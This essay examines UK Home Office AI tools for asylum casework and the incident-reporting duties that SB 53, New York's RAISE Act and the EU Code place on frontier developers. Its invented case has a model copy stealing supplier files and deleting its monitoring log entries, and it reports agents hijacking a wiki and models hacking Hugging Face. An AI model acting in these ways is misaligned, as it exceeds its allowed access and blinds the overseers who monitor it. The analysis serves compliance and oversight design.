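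A point-in-time version of an amended law is therefore often a reconstruction, even when it looks like a preserved document. For the text of Article 6 in 2001, the official sources are the Constitution as enacted and Amendment 26 as published. An archive should keep exact copies of both, with checksums, and link the reconstructed sentence to them. The Action record already has a place for the link to the amendment. A reader who doubts the reconstruction can then insert the word "housing" into the enacted text and compare the result with the reconstructed sentence.

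## The UK Home Office's asylum policy search and interview summaries

De Martim's database would let an official look up a law as it stood on a given day. An asylum decision also depends on what the claimant said in an interview. When the Home Office, the British interior ministry, decides an asylum claim, its caseworkers compare the claimant's account with the department's information about the country the claimant fled. The department now has one AI tool for claimants' accounts and another for the country information.

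Asylum Policy Search takes a caseworker's question, finds relevant passages in the Home Office's country policy and information notes, and writes an answer. Asylum Case Summarisation writes short summaries of interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. Both use OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, according to the Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026. The group campaigns against AI in immigration decisions, so the documents it has obtained deserve more weight than its interpretation of them.

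| | Policy Search | Case Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Source text | Country notes written by the Home Office | The claimant's interview transcript |
| Output | An answer to a typed question | A summary of the interview |
| References to the source | Yes | None in the pilot |
| Available to all caseworkers | July 2025 | April 2026 |
| Specialist checks since then | Ended by August 2026 | 203 summaries, April to July 2026 |

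The designers of Case Summarisation left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot technically simple. Sam Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, treats the live tool as lacking these references too, but his evidence is the report on the pilot.

Policy Search's anchors lead to notes that condense other reports. The Open Rights Group's *Automating the hostile environment* calls the tool's answers "summaries of summaries". The note is a sufficient source for the department's own policy, but a careful caseworker checking a statement about how a country's police behave may need to read the original report.

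In a hypothetical case, a woman says on page 9 of her transcript that police held her for two days after a demonstration, and on page 41 that officers came to her sister's house last month and asked where she was. The country note says that former demonstrators are unlikely to be at risk unless the authorities are still looking for them. The summary includes the detention but omits the visit. When the caseworker asks Policy Search about former demonstrators, it returns the note's sentence in full, with a correct reference. Everything the two tools produced is true, but the caseworker may still refuse the claim because nothing on the screen shows that the exception applies.

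### What the 2024 pilots measured

The main published evidence is the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025).

| | Case Summarisation | Policy Search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 each time | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
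| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Survey replies counted | 26 | 39 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The evaluators warn that all their methods relied on self-reporting, including caseworkers' logs of their own cases. The department chose offices that were available, so those offices may not be typical. A second survey on Case Summarisation drew only six replies, which the evaluators left out.

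The 23 minutes saved are 32% of the time spent reviewing transcripts, which implies a fall from about 72 minutes to 49. With Policy Search, caseworkers saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. The two groups in that pilot had similar mixes of nationalities and reasons for claiming asylum. The evaluation doesn't report whether the groups were equally experienced, and experience would also affect how fast somebody finds a policy.

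The evaluators also sampled decisions from each group and found that similar shares met the department's quality standard. They concluded that the tools had not affected decision quality. That conclusion is too strong, because they don't report the sample size, and a small sample could easily miss a moderate effect.

The Case Summarisation pilot also had technical specialists, the experienced staff who advise caseworkers and check their work, read every summary first. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without a summary. Because the pilot tested the tool together with a team that caught many of its worst summaries, the results are hard to apply to everyday use. According to the Open Rights Group, live summaries get no such quality assurance, apart from the sample in the table. When an MP asked what the department was doing to keep inaccurate or incomplete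 summaries from caseworkers, Alex Norris (2026), the minister then responsible, replied in a written answer, *Asylum*, that the tool can't decide a claim and that caseworkers must read all the evidence.

### Why confidence is a poor measure of accuracy

Users reported that Policy Search's answers had enough information and references for 82% of questions. In the survey, 79% of respondents (about 31 of 39) were confident that the tool accurately represented the country notes.

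To measure accuracy, someone would have to compare a set of answers with the notes, and the evaluation reports no such comparison for Policy Search. Caseworkers could tick "confident" whether or not they had opened the notes. If an answer left out an exception like the one in the invented case, a caseworker who hadn't opened the notes would be just as confident in it as in a complete answer. The problem is probably worst for new caseworkers. According to the evaluation, they find the search for country information particularly slow, so they have the most to gain from the tool, but they are also the least likely to know what an answer should have included.

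Users' low confidence doesn't measure accuracy either. In the other pilot, 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, or six people if the figure comes from the 26 survey replies. Those users may have read the transcripts most carefully.

A later survey shows that such opinions may not come from using the tools. *An inspection of asylum casework* (John Tuckett, 2026), a report by the independent inspector of borders and immigration, includes answers from 252 caseworkers in summer 2025. Of these, 138 answered a question about the accuracy and relevance of the AI tools they had used, and 52% of them rated the tools favourably. But 142 of the 252 had said they had not used any AI tool, so at least 28 people seem to have rated tools they had never tried. Many of them may have picked the neutral option.

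### The 203 summaries checked since April

Illingworth reports figures that the Home Office released under freedom of information law. After the rollout, specialists checked 203 summaries, of which 139 passed and 45 failed. The published accounts don't explain the other 19.

Summaries that fail, or that a checker flags for another reason, go to a second review. Of the 56 that had a second review, 30 failed. Illingworth writes that they "failed again", but only 45 summaries had failed the first review, so at least 11 of the 56 had not failed before. A possible explanation that fits the numbers, though this is a guess, is that the missing 19 were flagged without being passed or failed. In that case 64 summaries would have needed a second review, and eight would still have been waiting for one.

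| Way of counting | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| First review, all summaries | 45 of 203 | 22% |
| First review, known results only | 45 of 184 | 24% |
| First review, if the missing 19 also failed | 64 of 203 | 32% |
| Second review treated as final | 30 of 203 | 15% |

The Open Rights Group uses the 22% and 15% figures and points out that both are well above the pilot's 9%, as reported in *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* by the Electronic Immigration Network (EIN), a legal information service. The 15% figure is fairer if the second reviewer can overrule the first. Either figure could mislead if the specialists did not pick the summaries at random.

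The group also says that the specialists checked only 0.3% of the summaries the tool produced. That percentage is much less certain because it relies on an estimate of 70,000 cases, made by multiplying an average monthly caseload by four. The Home Office hasn't disclosed the number of summaries, and the tool became operational only on 27 April. Tuckett reports that the number of people waiting for a first decision fell below 50,000 in November 2025, so 70,000 interview summaries by July seems too many. If the real number were 20,000, the specialists would have checked 1%.

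The exact percentage sampled makes little difference to the estimated failure rate, because a random sample of 203 gives a similarly precise estimate whether the total is 20,000 or 70,000. The more serious problem is that caseworkers also receive the summaries outside the sample. At a failure rate of 15% to 22%, a specialist would have rejected 150 to 220 of every 1,000 of these.

### Can a summary fail for leaving out a key fact?

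A summary can fail for an omission only if the omission leads the specialist to judge the summary not useful. The specialists' form has five criteria. Illingworth quotes the Home Office's explanation that a summary fails if it is "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or scores 2 or below for consistency, meaning agreement with the facts in the transcript. The specialist also scores relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score can't by itself cause a summary to fail.

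The invented summary would probably pass. What it includes agrees with the transcript, and it gives the caseworker a broad idea of the case. If it had also left out the detention, a specialist might have failed it as useless for orientation. The specialist decides how much a summary can omit and still pass.

In the pilot, missing information was itself a reason to remove a summary. The later rule is looser on this point, yet the failure rate rose. The transcripts may have been harder, or the checkers stricter in other ways. Counting omissions as failures could only have increased the 45. The Home Office must already have relevance scores for the checked summaries, and publishing them would show how often the summaries left out key facts.

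Invented material is easier to expose than an omission, because a lawyer who looks for a cited document will discover that it doesn't exist, while a summary that leaves out the police visit on page 41 gives no sign that anything is missing. In July 2026 a judge accused the Home Office of citing an "AI hallucinated" document when it refused a Moroccan woman and her child, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). It is unclear whether either of the Home Office's asylum tools was involved, and Tuckett found that some staff had improperly used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot in decision letters and interviews.

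Page references would solve only part of this problem. If every sentence in the summary had one, the caseworker could check the detention on page 9 but would have nothing directing them to page 41. The tool could also list the pages that no sentence cites, so a caseworker who saw pages 38 to 44 on the list would know to look there first.

The claimant is best placed to notice the omission. She may correct the transcript, Illingworth notes, but she can't see the summary. Anna Turley, who succeeded Norris as minister, confirmed in August that the department doesn't specifically tell claimants about the use of AI. Showing them the summary wouldn't catch every error, because omissions can also help a weak claim. A claimant would have no reason to point out that the summary had left out a contradiction in her account. Asylum is sometimes granted wrongly. In one internal check that Tuckett describes,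 37 of 47 sampled decisions to grant asylum had too little evidence behind them.

### The legal dispute and the 23 minutes

Ministers defend both tools in the same way. Norris told Parliament that caseworkers can't use Case Summarisation to decide a claim, that they must read all the evidence, and that quality checks cover whether they considered every document. The department's spokesperson defended the tools similarly in October 2026, describing them as help with "navigating interview records and policy information".

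The opposing case is in the Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), which the group commissioned from the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims* quotes its central objection, that both tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider" and may "filter out" crucial information. Caseworkers have a legal duty to consider all the relevant evidence, so the barristers argue that a decision may be unlawful if the caseworker relied on a summary that omitted some of it. They also argue that fairness requires the Home Office to tell claimants about the tools and give them the summaries, and that the department may have a duty to investigate the tools' accuracy before using them.

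The barristers' advice was written for a campaign group and is not a court judgment. It doesn't directly contradict ministers' account of what caseworkers have to do, because it describes what could go wrong if they don't do it. A court considering the argument about overlooked evidence would want to know whether the caseworker had read the transcript.

The pilot gives some indirect evidence. Caseworkers with summaries spent 23 minutes less reviewing transcripts, although reading both the summary and the transcript would have given them more to read than the transcript alone. Illingworth concludes that the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the transcript.

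That conclusion goes a little too far. Users described the summary as a refresher, and it was partly meant to help caseworkers return to a case they already knew. A caseworker could read the whole transcript once, then use the summary instead of rereading it before writing the decision. An average of 49 minutes doesn't rule out one full reading, since it allows about a minute per page for a 50-page transcript. But a second reading is still useful, because a caseworker who noticed the police visit in March may have forgotten it by May. The pilot's figures can't show whether caseworkers skipped second readings or first ones.

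Some of the caseworkers interviewed said they had saved very little time because the summary didn't show where its information came from. This is harder to reconcile with the ministers' account. The caseworkers presumably had to search the transcript for each point they wanted to check. If so, those who checked most carefully saved the least time, and the average saving came mainly from those who checked less.

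The ministers' account fits Policy Search better. Finding the right section of the right country note takes time but little judgement, so software can do it without replacing the caseworker's reasoning. The caseworker can then read the cited section. But the evaluation doesn't separate time spent searching from time spent reading, so part of the 37 minutes saved may come from reading less.

It is also unclear whether the savings have sped up the system. The Open Rights Group calculates that monthly first decisions since April 2026 were about 42% below the same period in 2025, while the average time from interview to decision rose by 29%. But Bot Mutiny, citing WIRED, reports that the number of people waiting for a first decision halved in the year to June, so caseworkers had fewer claims to decide, and these figures don't prove that the tools failed.

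### Do caseworkers check the sources and catch errors?

The evaluation doesn't report how often caseworkers opened the references in Policy Search, or how many errors they found in either tool's output. Eleven people gave interviews, and none of those interviewed about Case Summarisation felt that a summary had influenced their decision. However, someone who relied on an incomplete summary without knowing it would have said the same.

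The department has a feedback inbox for bad summaries, and Illingworth reports that it received seven messages in four months. At failure rates of 15% or more, caseworkers must have received far more than seven summaries that a specialist would have rejected, so the department can't rely on their reports to learn how well the tool works. Nor can it use the inbox to tell how many errors caseworkers missed, because they may have spotted the errors and been too busy to write in.

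*AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing from the Open Rights Group and SOAS University of London, says that no rule requires caseworkers to compare the output with its source. Norris confirmed that Policy Search had no standard operating procedure, though he said caseworkers had received comprehensive training. Caseworkers must still read all the evidence, but that is a different task from comparing it with the summary. A caseworker can read 50 pages in the morning, look at the summary in the afternoon, and not notice that a detail from page 41 is missing.

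Conditions in the asylum offices make careful checking less likely. In Tuckett's survey, 84% of caseworkers said senior managers prioritised the quantity of their work over its quality. Staff were leaving at a rate of 42% a year, typically after about 11 months in the job. CIOMS warns that people trust automated output too readily, and new caseworkers who are behind on a target are probably even more likely to do so.

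Caseworkers without AI also make many mistakes. By Tuckett's count, only 54% of sampled decisions met the quality standard in the year to October 2025, although the Home Office's own figure was 62%. Case Summarisation was not generally released until after that period, but all caseworkers had access to Policy Search for the last few months of it. A summary that is wrong 15% of the time might still help a caseworker who would have overlooked more without it. But the same figures undermine the ministers' defence, which depends on caseworkers catching the tools' errors.

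As a second line of checking, senior caseworkers are supposed to review the technical specialists' work every two months, but some offices weren't doing this. Where the reviews took place, only 38% of the assessments on decisions were satisfactory. Since technical specialists also screened the pilot summaries, the 9% they removed may be an undercount.

The Home Office could use existing cases to check whether caseworkers rely too much on the summaries. It could read the decisions in cases where the summary failed because it contradicted the transcript, or had a low relevance score. If a decision discusses the police visit that the summary left out, the caseworker probably found it in the transcript. If many decisions repeat the summaries' errors and omissions, caseworkers are relying on them too much. The comparison should include some cases with good summaries, because caseworkers also overlook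 facts that a summary contains.

Policy Search would be even easier to study. The department logs every question, according to the Home Office's written answer *Asylum*. If it also stored each answer, the version of the country note behind it and whether the caseworker opened the reference, specialists could measure how accurate the answers were and how often caseworkers checked them. But although Norris told Parliament in April that testing was continuing, Turley confirmed in August that it had ended.

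Outsiders can do little of this themselves. The ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) records the Information Commissioner's June 2026 ruling that the Home Office could withhold material on how it had evaluated the pilots. The department has promised to publish updated evaluations, and the borders inspectorate has asked the Open Rights Group for more information while it plans next year's inspections. New results may soon be needed anyway. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI told WIRED it will retire GPT-4 in January. If that includes the version behind the two tools, the Home Office will have to switch models, and the 9% and 22% figures will not apply to the summaries that caseworkers then receive.

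## Safety rules for AI developers: one question answered for several roles

A Home Office caseworker applies one department's policy, but a company that develops advanced AI may have to report a serious incident under two US state laws and EU rules. It may also have published its own promises. The deadlines start from different events, and the reports go to different offices.

In an invented case, a large developer sells a model in California, New York and the EU. At 9:00 on Monday 4 January 2027, one of its engineers finds that a copy running inside the company spent the weekend taking files from a supplier with a stolen password. The copy then deleted the entries about this from the log that the company uses to monitor it. Nobody has been hurt. If the incident meets the legal definitions and every clock started at 9:00, these are the deadlines:

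| Rule | Report by | Report to |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Thursday 7 January, 9:00 (72 hours) | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| The EU's Code of Practice, for companies that signed it | Saturday 9 January (5 days) | The European Commission's AI Office, and national authorities where applicable |
| California's SB 53 | Tuesday 19 January (15 days) | The state's Office of Emergency Services |

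If the incident puts someone at imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, both states require the company to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Most of the work is deciding whether the definitions apply and when each reporting period began.

### Whether the incident counts

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the current RAISE Act, define a "critical safety incident" in almost the same words. There are four kinds:

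- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

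A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that comes from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon such as a biological one, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evading control.

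Since nobody was hurt and the damage is far below $1 billion, only the fourth kind could apply to the stolen files. Deleting log entries looks like deception, and nobody was testing for it, but the definitions leave open what counts as a "materially increased" risk. An assistant can set out the facts on each side, but a person has to decide. The answer should give that person's name, phone number and deputy, because the deadline still applies after the question is referred. A tester can check this by giving the assistant a set of ambiguous incidents and counting how often it answers "consult a lawyer" without naming anyone to contact.

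Article 55 of the EU's AI Act (European Union, 2024) requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary Code of Practice sets specific deadlines. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The theft of the files probably falls under the five-day limit. A company that hasn't signed has no fixed number of days, so 9 January would only be a guide.

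Real incidents can be harder to classify. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes how OpenAI's agents took over a dormant website for two months and posted there about 18,000 times, partly to send messages to one another. Nobody has demonstrated any harm, so none of the Code's deadlines clearly applies. OpenAI filed a report, but the Commission wouldn't say when.

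California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a different incident, in which OpenAI's experimental models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible was never released, and TNW points out that the Article 55 duties begin only when a model goes on the market. The state definition has no such limit, but applying it would require deciding whether a test in which models hacked a real company was "designed to elicit" deception of the developer. An assistant shouldn't decide either point by itself.

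The rules that apply also depend on how much computation was used to train the model. The state laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, while the EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25. A developer whose model took 5 × 10^25 operations might therefore have to report only in the EU. Both states can fine only "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, but smaller developers of frontier models have the same duty to report incidents. If an assistant told one of these smaller developers only that "no fine applies", it would be right, but the company might miss its duty to report and break the law.

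### When each clock starts

California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident. New York's 72 hours run from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. Under the Code, the days run from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and it must report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that the model caused the breach.

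Suppose the company's incident board confirms on Tuesday at 15:00 that the deletions qualify. The New York deadline is Friday at 15:00 if it runs from that determination, but Thursday at 9:00, thirty hours earlier, if Monday's facts already supported a reasonable belief. The statute joins the two starting points with "or" and doesn't rank them, so the cautious reading uses the earlier one. The period may have started even before Monday if an automatic alert arrived on Saturday and nobody read it.

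In the invented case, version 4 of the company's published safety framework promises to notify the authorities within 48 hours of confirming an incident. That period ends on Thursday at 15:00, six hours after New York's 72-hour legal deadline, because it starts later. An assistant that compared only the two numbers would treat the company's rule as stricter and tell the engineer to follow it. The interpretation layer therefore has to store the starting event with every deadline.

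The 24-hour limit starts when the company discovers the imminent danger, which may be days after it discovered the incident. In California the ordinary deadline is "subject to" the emergency one, so a company might argue that a call to the police replaces the report to the Office of Emergency Services. Making both reports would be safer. The record also needs a time zone, because 16:00 on Monday in San Francisco is already Tuesday in Brussels.

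### Which texts to keep

The preservation layer should hold official copies of the enacted SB 53, the amended RAISE Act, the AI Act with its amendments, the Code, and every version of the company's framework. The web edition of the Code also offers AI-generated translations, although the official text exists only in English. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, refers readers to the official source and marks its own summary as awaiting review.

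A web search for the RAISE Act returns several out-of-date answers. The governor signed the first version on 19 December 2025 and the amendment that replaced it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* summarises the first version, under which reports would have gone to the attorney general and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the governor's memo on the planned changes, in which the 72 hours start only once a determination is made. Public.Law's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has six sections, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) has ten.

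The most harmful error is in JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, which gives the law's effective date as 1 July 2027 instead of the statute's 1 January 2027. An assistant that used the wrong date would tell the company that it had no duty to New York on 4 January.

SB 53 has the same problem. A California State Assembly analysis describes an earlier text in which a catastrophe meant more than 100 deaths. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025), the unedited output of the language model Claude Opus 4.1, lists "dangerous capability" and "large developer" as defined terms, but neither is in the enacted law. Stanford clearly labels the analysis as machine output, but readers still have to notice that the bill changed afterwards.

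In the EU, the main risk is confusing two incident-reporting duties. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) concerns Article 73, which requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as some used in hiring, to report to national authorities. The European Commission (2025) states in the draft that it does not deal with Article 55, which covers the most capable models. The Commission published a separate template for those models on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025). The titles are so alike that a similarity search could easily return the wrong form.

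It is also unclear whether Article 73 has any practical effect yet. A July 2026 amendment postponed the main high-risk rules, for many systems until 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the postponement as covering Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, which do not include Article 73. But those sections contain the provisions that classify systems as high-risk, so the duty probably has little to apply to in January 2027. If the model from the invented case also runs inside a hiring tool, a lawyer should confirm this.

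### Typed statements with anchors

Once the texts are in place, the interpretation layer can break the answer into statements, each with a type and an anchor. This table uses the invented framework.

| Type | Statement | Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it | SB 53, § 22757.13(c)(1) |
| Duty | Report it to the office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of a determination or of facts supporting a reasonable belief | RAISE, § 1422(3)(a) |
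| Duty | Disclose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury to a suitable authority within 24 hours | SB 53, § 22757.13(c)(2); RAISE, § 1422(3)(b) |
| Duty | Report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay | AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) |
| Definition | The four kinds of critical safety incident | SB 53, § 22757.11(d); RAISE, § 1420(4) |
| Exception | RAISE covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | RAISE, § 1425 |
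| Voluntary commitment | Report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days | Code, Measure 9.3 |
| Voluntary commitment | Notify the authorities within 48 hours of confirming an incident | Company framework, version 4 |
| Silence | No provision on employees who report concerns | RAISE, §§ 1420–1429, full text |

Each anchor should also carry the version date and the exact words, which the table omits for space.

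Both states may designate a federal reporting standard as an adequate substitute for their own, and a developer that has declared its intention to use that standard follows it instead. In New York, the developer must still send the state a copy of each report. The statutes don't show whether such a designation exists or what the developer has declared, so the system needs to get both facts from other sources.

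The law and the company's promises are labelled separately, but they overlap. A company chooses what its framework promises, but California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE both require a large developer to comply with its own framework and allow fines of up to $1 million if it doesn't. New York allows up to $3 million for later violations. If the company misses its 48-hour promise, it may therefore break state law even when it meets the states' reporting deadlines.

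The assistant should still describe the 48 hours as the company's promise and state separately that the law penalises breaking it. To test this, the designers could change the promise from 48 hours to 96 and ask again. The promise should change in every view that shows it, and the statutory deadlines should stay the same.

### What each role sees

In the invented company, Helen Brandt is the lawyer on call for incidents.

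| View | What it shows on 4 January |
|---|---|
| Incident engineer | Call Helen Brandt or her deputy now. Write down when you found this and keep the logs. Say at once if anybody could be hurt, because one deadline is then 24 hours. The first ordinary deadline may be Thursday at 9:00. |
| Compliance officer | Every deadline with its starting event, recipient and anchor; the open question about "materially increased" risk; what each report must contain |
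| Employee thinking of reporting a concern | Whom the employee may tell, which conditions the legal protection has, and where to get advice outside the company |
| Member of the public | How to report an incident to either state, and why the company's own report will not be public |

The engineer doesn't need the definition of catastrophic risk, but does need the line about danger to people, because such danger changes the duty. Testers can therefore check every view by changing one fact in the case, such as whether anybody is in danger or whether the model operates in New York, and asking the question again. If the legal answer changes but a view that covers the point doesn't, that view has lost a condition.

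The compliance officer needs more detail about what to report. Both states require the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model, as this one did. A report under the Code also covers the chain of events, the harm and the company's response. A signatory must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then submit a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

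SB 53 sets no reporting deadline for employees, because it protects those who report but does not require them to. It forbids developers to retaliate against "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague with power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, which requires only a good-faith belief, and send monthly updates to the person who used it.

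"SB 53 protects staff who report safety concerns" would therefore be a dangerous summary, because a salesperson who isn't a covered employee might rely on it. California's general whistleblower law may still protect that person. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provision, but other New York laws may apply.

The employee's part of SB 53 also has its own definition of a critical safety incident, which includes the theft of a model's weights even if the theft damages only property. Somebody who handles that risk can be a covered employee, although the company may not have to report such a theft to the state. A system that stored one definition per term would get one of these answers wrong, so the system must record which part of the law each definition governs.

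A member of the public can report an incident to either state's office. The offices must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review reports from the public. Public-records laws don't give access to developers' reports. California must publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027, and New York from 2028.

Views may omit details but must not contradict one another. Software can check this by extracting the recipient, starting event and deadline from each view and flagging any values that differ, while ignoring missing ones. Each value needs to be labelled with the name of its law, because otherwise "72 hours" for the engineer and "15 days" for the public would look like a contradiction.

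### Marking answers as stale

When a stored provision changes, the system should mark as stale every answer that cites it until someone has checked that answer. Designers can test this with the RAISE Act's history by loading the first version, generating answers for all four roles, loading the amendment, and confirming that every answer naming the old recipients is marked stale.

Marking too many answers is also a fault, because staff will start to ignore the warnings. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the EU's July 2026 amendment, lists eleven changes to the AI Act but reports that the duties for general-purpose models continue to apply. A system that compared whole files would mark every answer about the Act. If it compared individual provisions instead, it would not mark answers about the Article 55 deadline, but it would still have to mark those about enforcement, because the amendment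 gave the AI Office new powers to request information, order remedies and impose fines.

Neither method catches a new law, which can make an answer incomplete without changing any text it cites. Illinois, for example, has also enacted incident-reporting rules for these developers, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes. The list of jurisdictions therefore needs its own review date and someone responsible for it. Offices also change, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) identifies the New York office that will oversee incident reports as DIGIT, a name that does not appear in the statute.

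### When a developer rewrites its framework

A company can change its framework much faster than a legislature can change a statute. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, changed substantially between December 2023 and April 2025. The first version tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories, but the second stopped tracking it and left it to other policies. The second version added that OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If asked whether the framework commits OpenAI to assessing persuasion before a release, an assistant would answer yes from the first version and no from the second.

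That revision came before SB 53. Under SB 53 and RAISE, a large developer that makes a "material modification" must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Neither law defines "material", so someone has to judge which edits qualify. The Code has no such threshold, so a signatory must give every update a version number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. It must also give the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of approving it, but may owe the public only a summary.

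Two versions can be in use at once during the 30 days allowed for publication. Suppose the invented company adopted version 5 on 20 December and plans to publish it on 19 January, the last permitted day. On 4 January, the engineer works from version 5 while the public still reads version 4. Their views may differ even though the software is working correctly, so both must show the version number. If version 5 dropped the 48-hour promise, Helen Brandt has to decide whether the company is still bound by it.

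Neither state law expressly requires a company to keep superseded frameworks online, but a company that redacts a published framework must keep the unredacted information for five years. New York's office may make rules requiring developers to send it their frameworks, and it could then build an official archive. The AI Office will receive successive versions from signatories, but outsiders don't get access to them as a result. Anyone who wants to compare 2026 promises with 2027 ones should save dated copies with checksums now, preferably somewhere the company can't edit them.

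### An assistant that interprets its owner's rules

The company would benefit from narrow readings of "discovering" and "materially increased", and it controls the assistant that explains them. Its lawyers might instruct the assistant that the company discovers an incident only when the incident board confirms it. In the invented case, this would move the California deadline by a day, and nobody who read "20 January" would know that the company had chosen the date from which the deadline was counted.

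Human compliance officers have the same conflict of interest, and a company is entitled to take a legal position. But an assistant gives that position to every employee who asks, in the same neutral tone as the statute's text. The interpretation layer should therefore store the position as the company's reading, with its author and date, next to the words it interprets. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, does something similar in a safety framework it drafted. The framework links its parts to the rules they come from and introduces one of METR's own judgements with "We interpret this requirement".

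The designers can test for bias by replacing the company's name with a competitor's and asking the same questions. On identical facts, the assistant should not say that the competitor has to report and the company doesn't. This test won't catch a narrow reading that the assistant applies to everyone, so an outside lawyer should also review how the assistant interprets disputed terms.

The assistant may also run on the model that deleted the log entries. If so, the company can't rely on the assistant to judge whether the deletions count as deception, and should use another model or none during an incident.

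The conflict is worse for an employee with a concern, because a question such as "Can I tell the attorney general about this?" reveals that the employee is considering a report, and the employer may hold the logs. An anonymous reporting channel is of little use if the employee had to sign in to ask how it works. The employee's view should be a page that people can read without identifying themselves, and it should include the statutory text and contacts outside the company.

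Answers for the public carry a separate legal risk. Both states prohibit a large developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A court might treat an answer from a company's chatbot as the company's statement. The safest public view would quote the framework and leave out any claim that the company has followed it.

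### Showing the passages without interpreting them

A much simpler system would show each role the relevant passages, with their dates and official links, and generate no text. The question depends on about a dozen passages, which a lawyer could select in an afternoon. No language model could then drop a condition or soften a "must". This would also reduce the company's influence, though not eliminate it, because someone still chooses which passages to show.

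However, the passages are hard to use under pressure, and a tired engineer could read them in full and still miscount the hours before a deadline. SB 53's 15-day duty refers to a "critical safety incident", which an earlier section defines partly through "catastrophic risk", a term with three exclusions. The provision limiting New York's law to models connected with the state comes three sections after the deadline.

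But this question is predictable, and the company can answer most of it before anything goes wrong. A lawyer can write the engineer's four sentences in advance and check them whenever a source changes. The compliance officer can use the passages and a small program that calculates the deadlines from the times entered. The passages and a short explanation approved by an outside lawyer would probably serve the employee and the public best. A language model could still help by monitoring for amendments and drafting updates for review, but it wouldn't need to write an answer on the morning of 4 January.

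## Policy documents drafted by AI

An assistant may also have to explain rules that another language model wrote. In 2023 a Brazilian city passed an ordinance that ChatGPT had drafted, and in 2025 reports for the US and Australian governments cited works that don't exist. Such documents are no harder to preserve than any others, but a link to an exact passage in one can show less than it seems to, because a council can lawfully adopt a text whose claims have no support. Adoption explains why people have to follow a text, but the reason to believe its claims is its derivation, meaning the evidence and reasoning it came from.

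### The Porto Alegre ordinance

Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, asked ChatGPT for a law to stop the water department from charging owners to replace stolen meters. Scottish Legal News' *Brazil* prints his one-sentence prompt and reports that the draft took 15 seconds. Jeantet and Savarese (2023) write in *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer* that he presented the draft to his colleagues unchanged and without mentioning where it came from.

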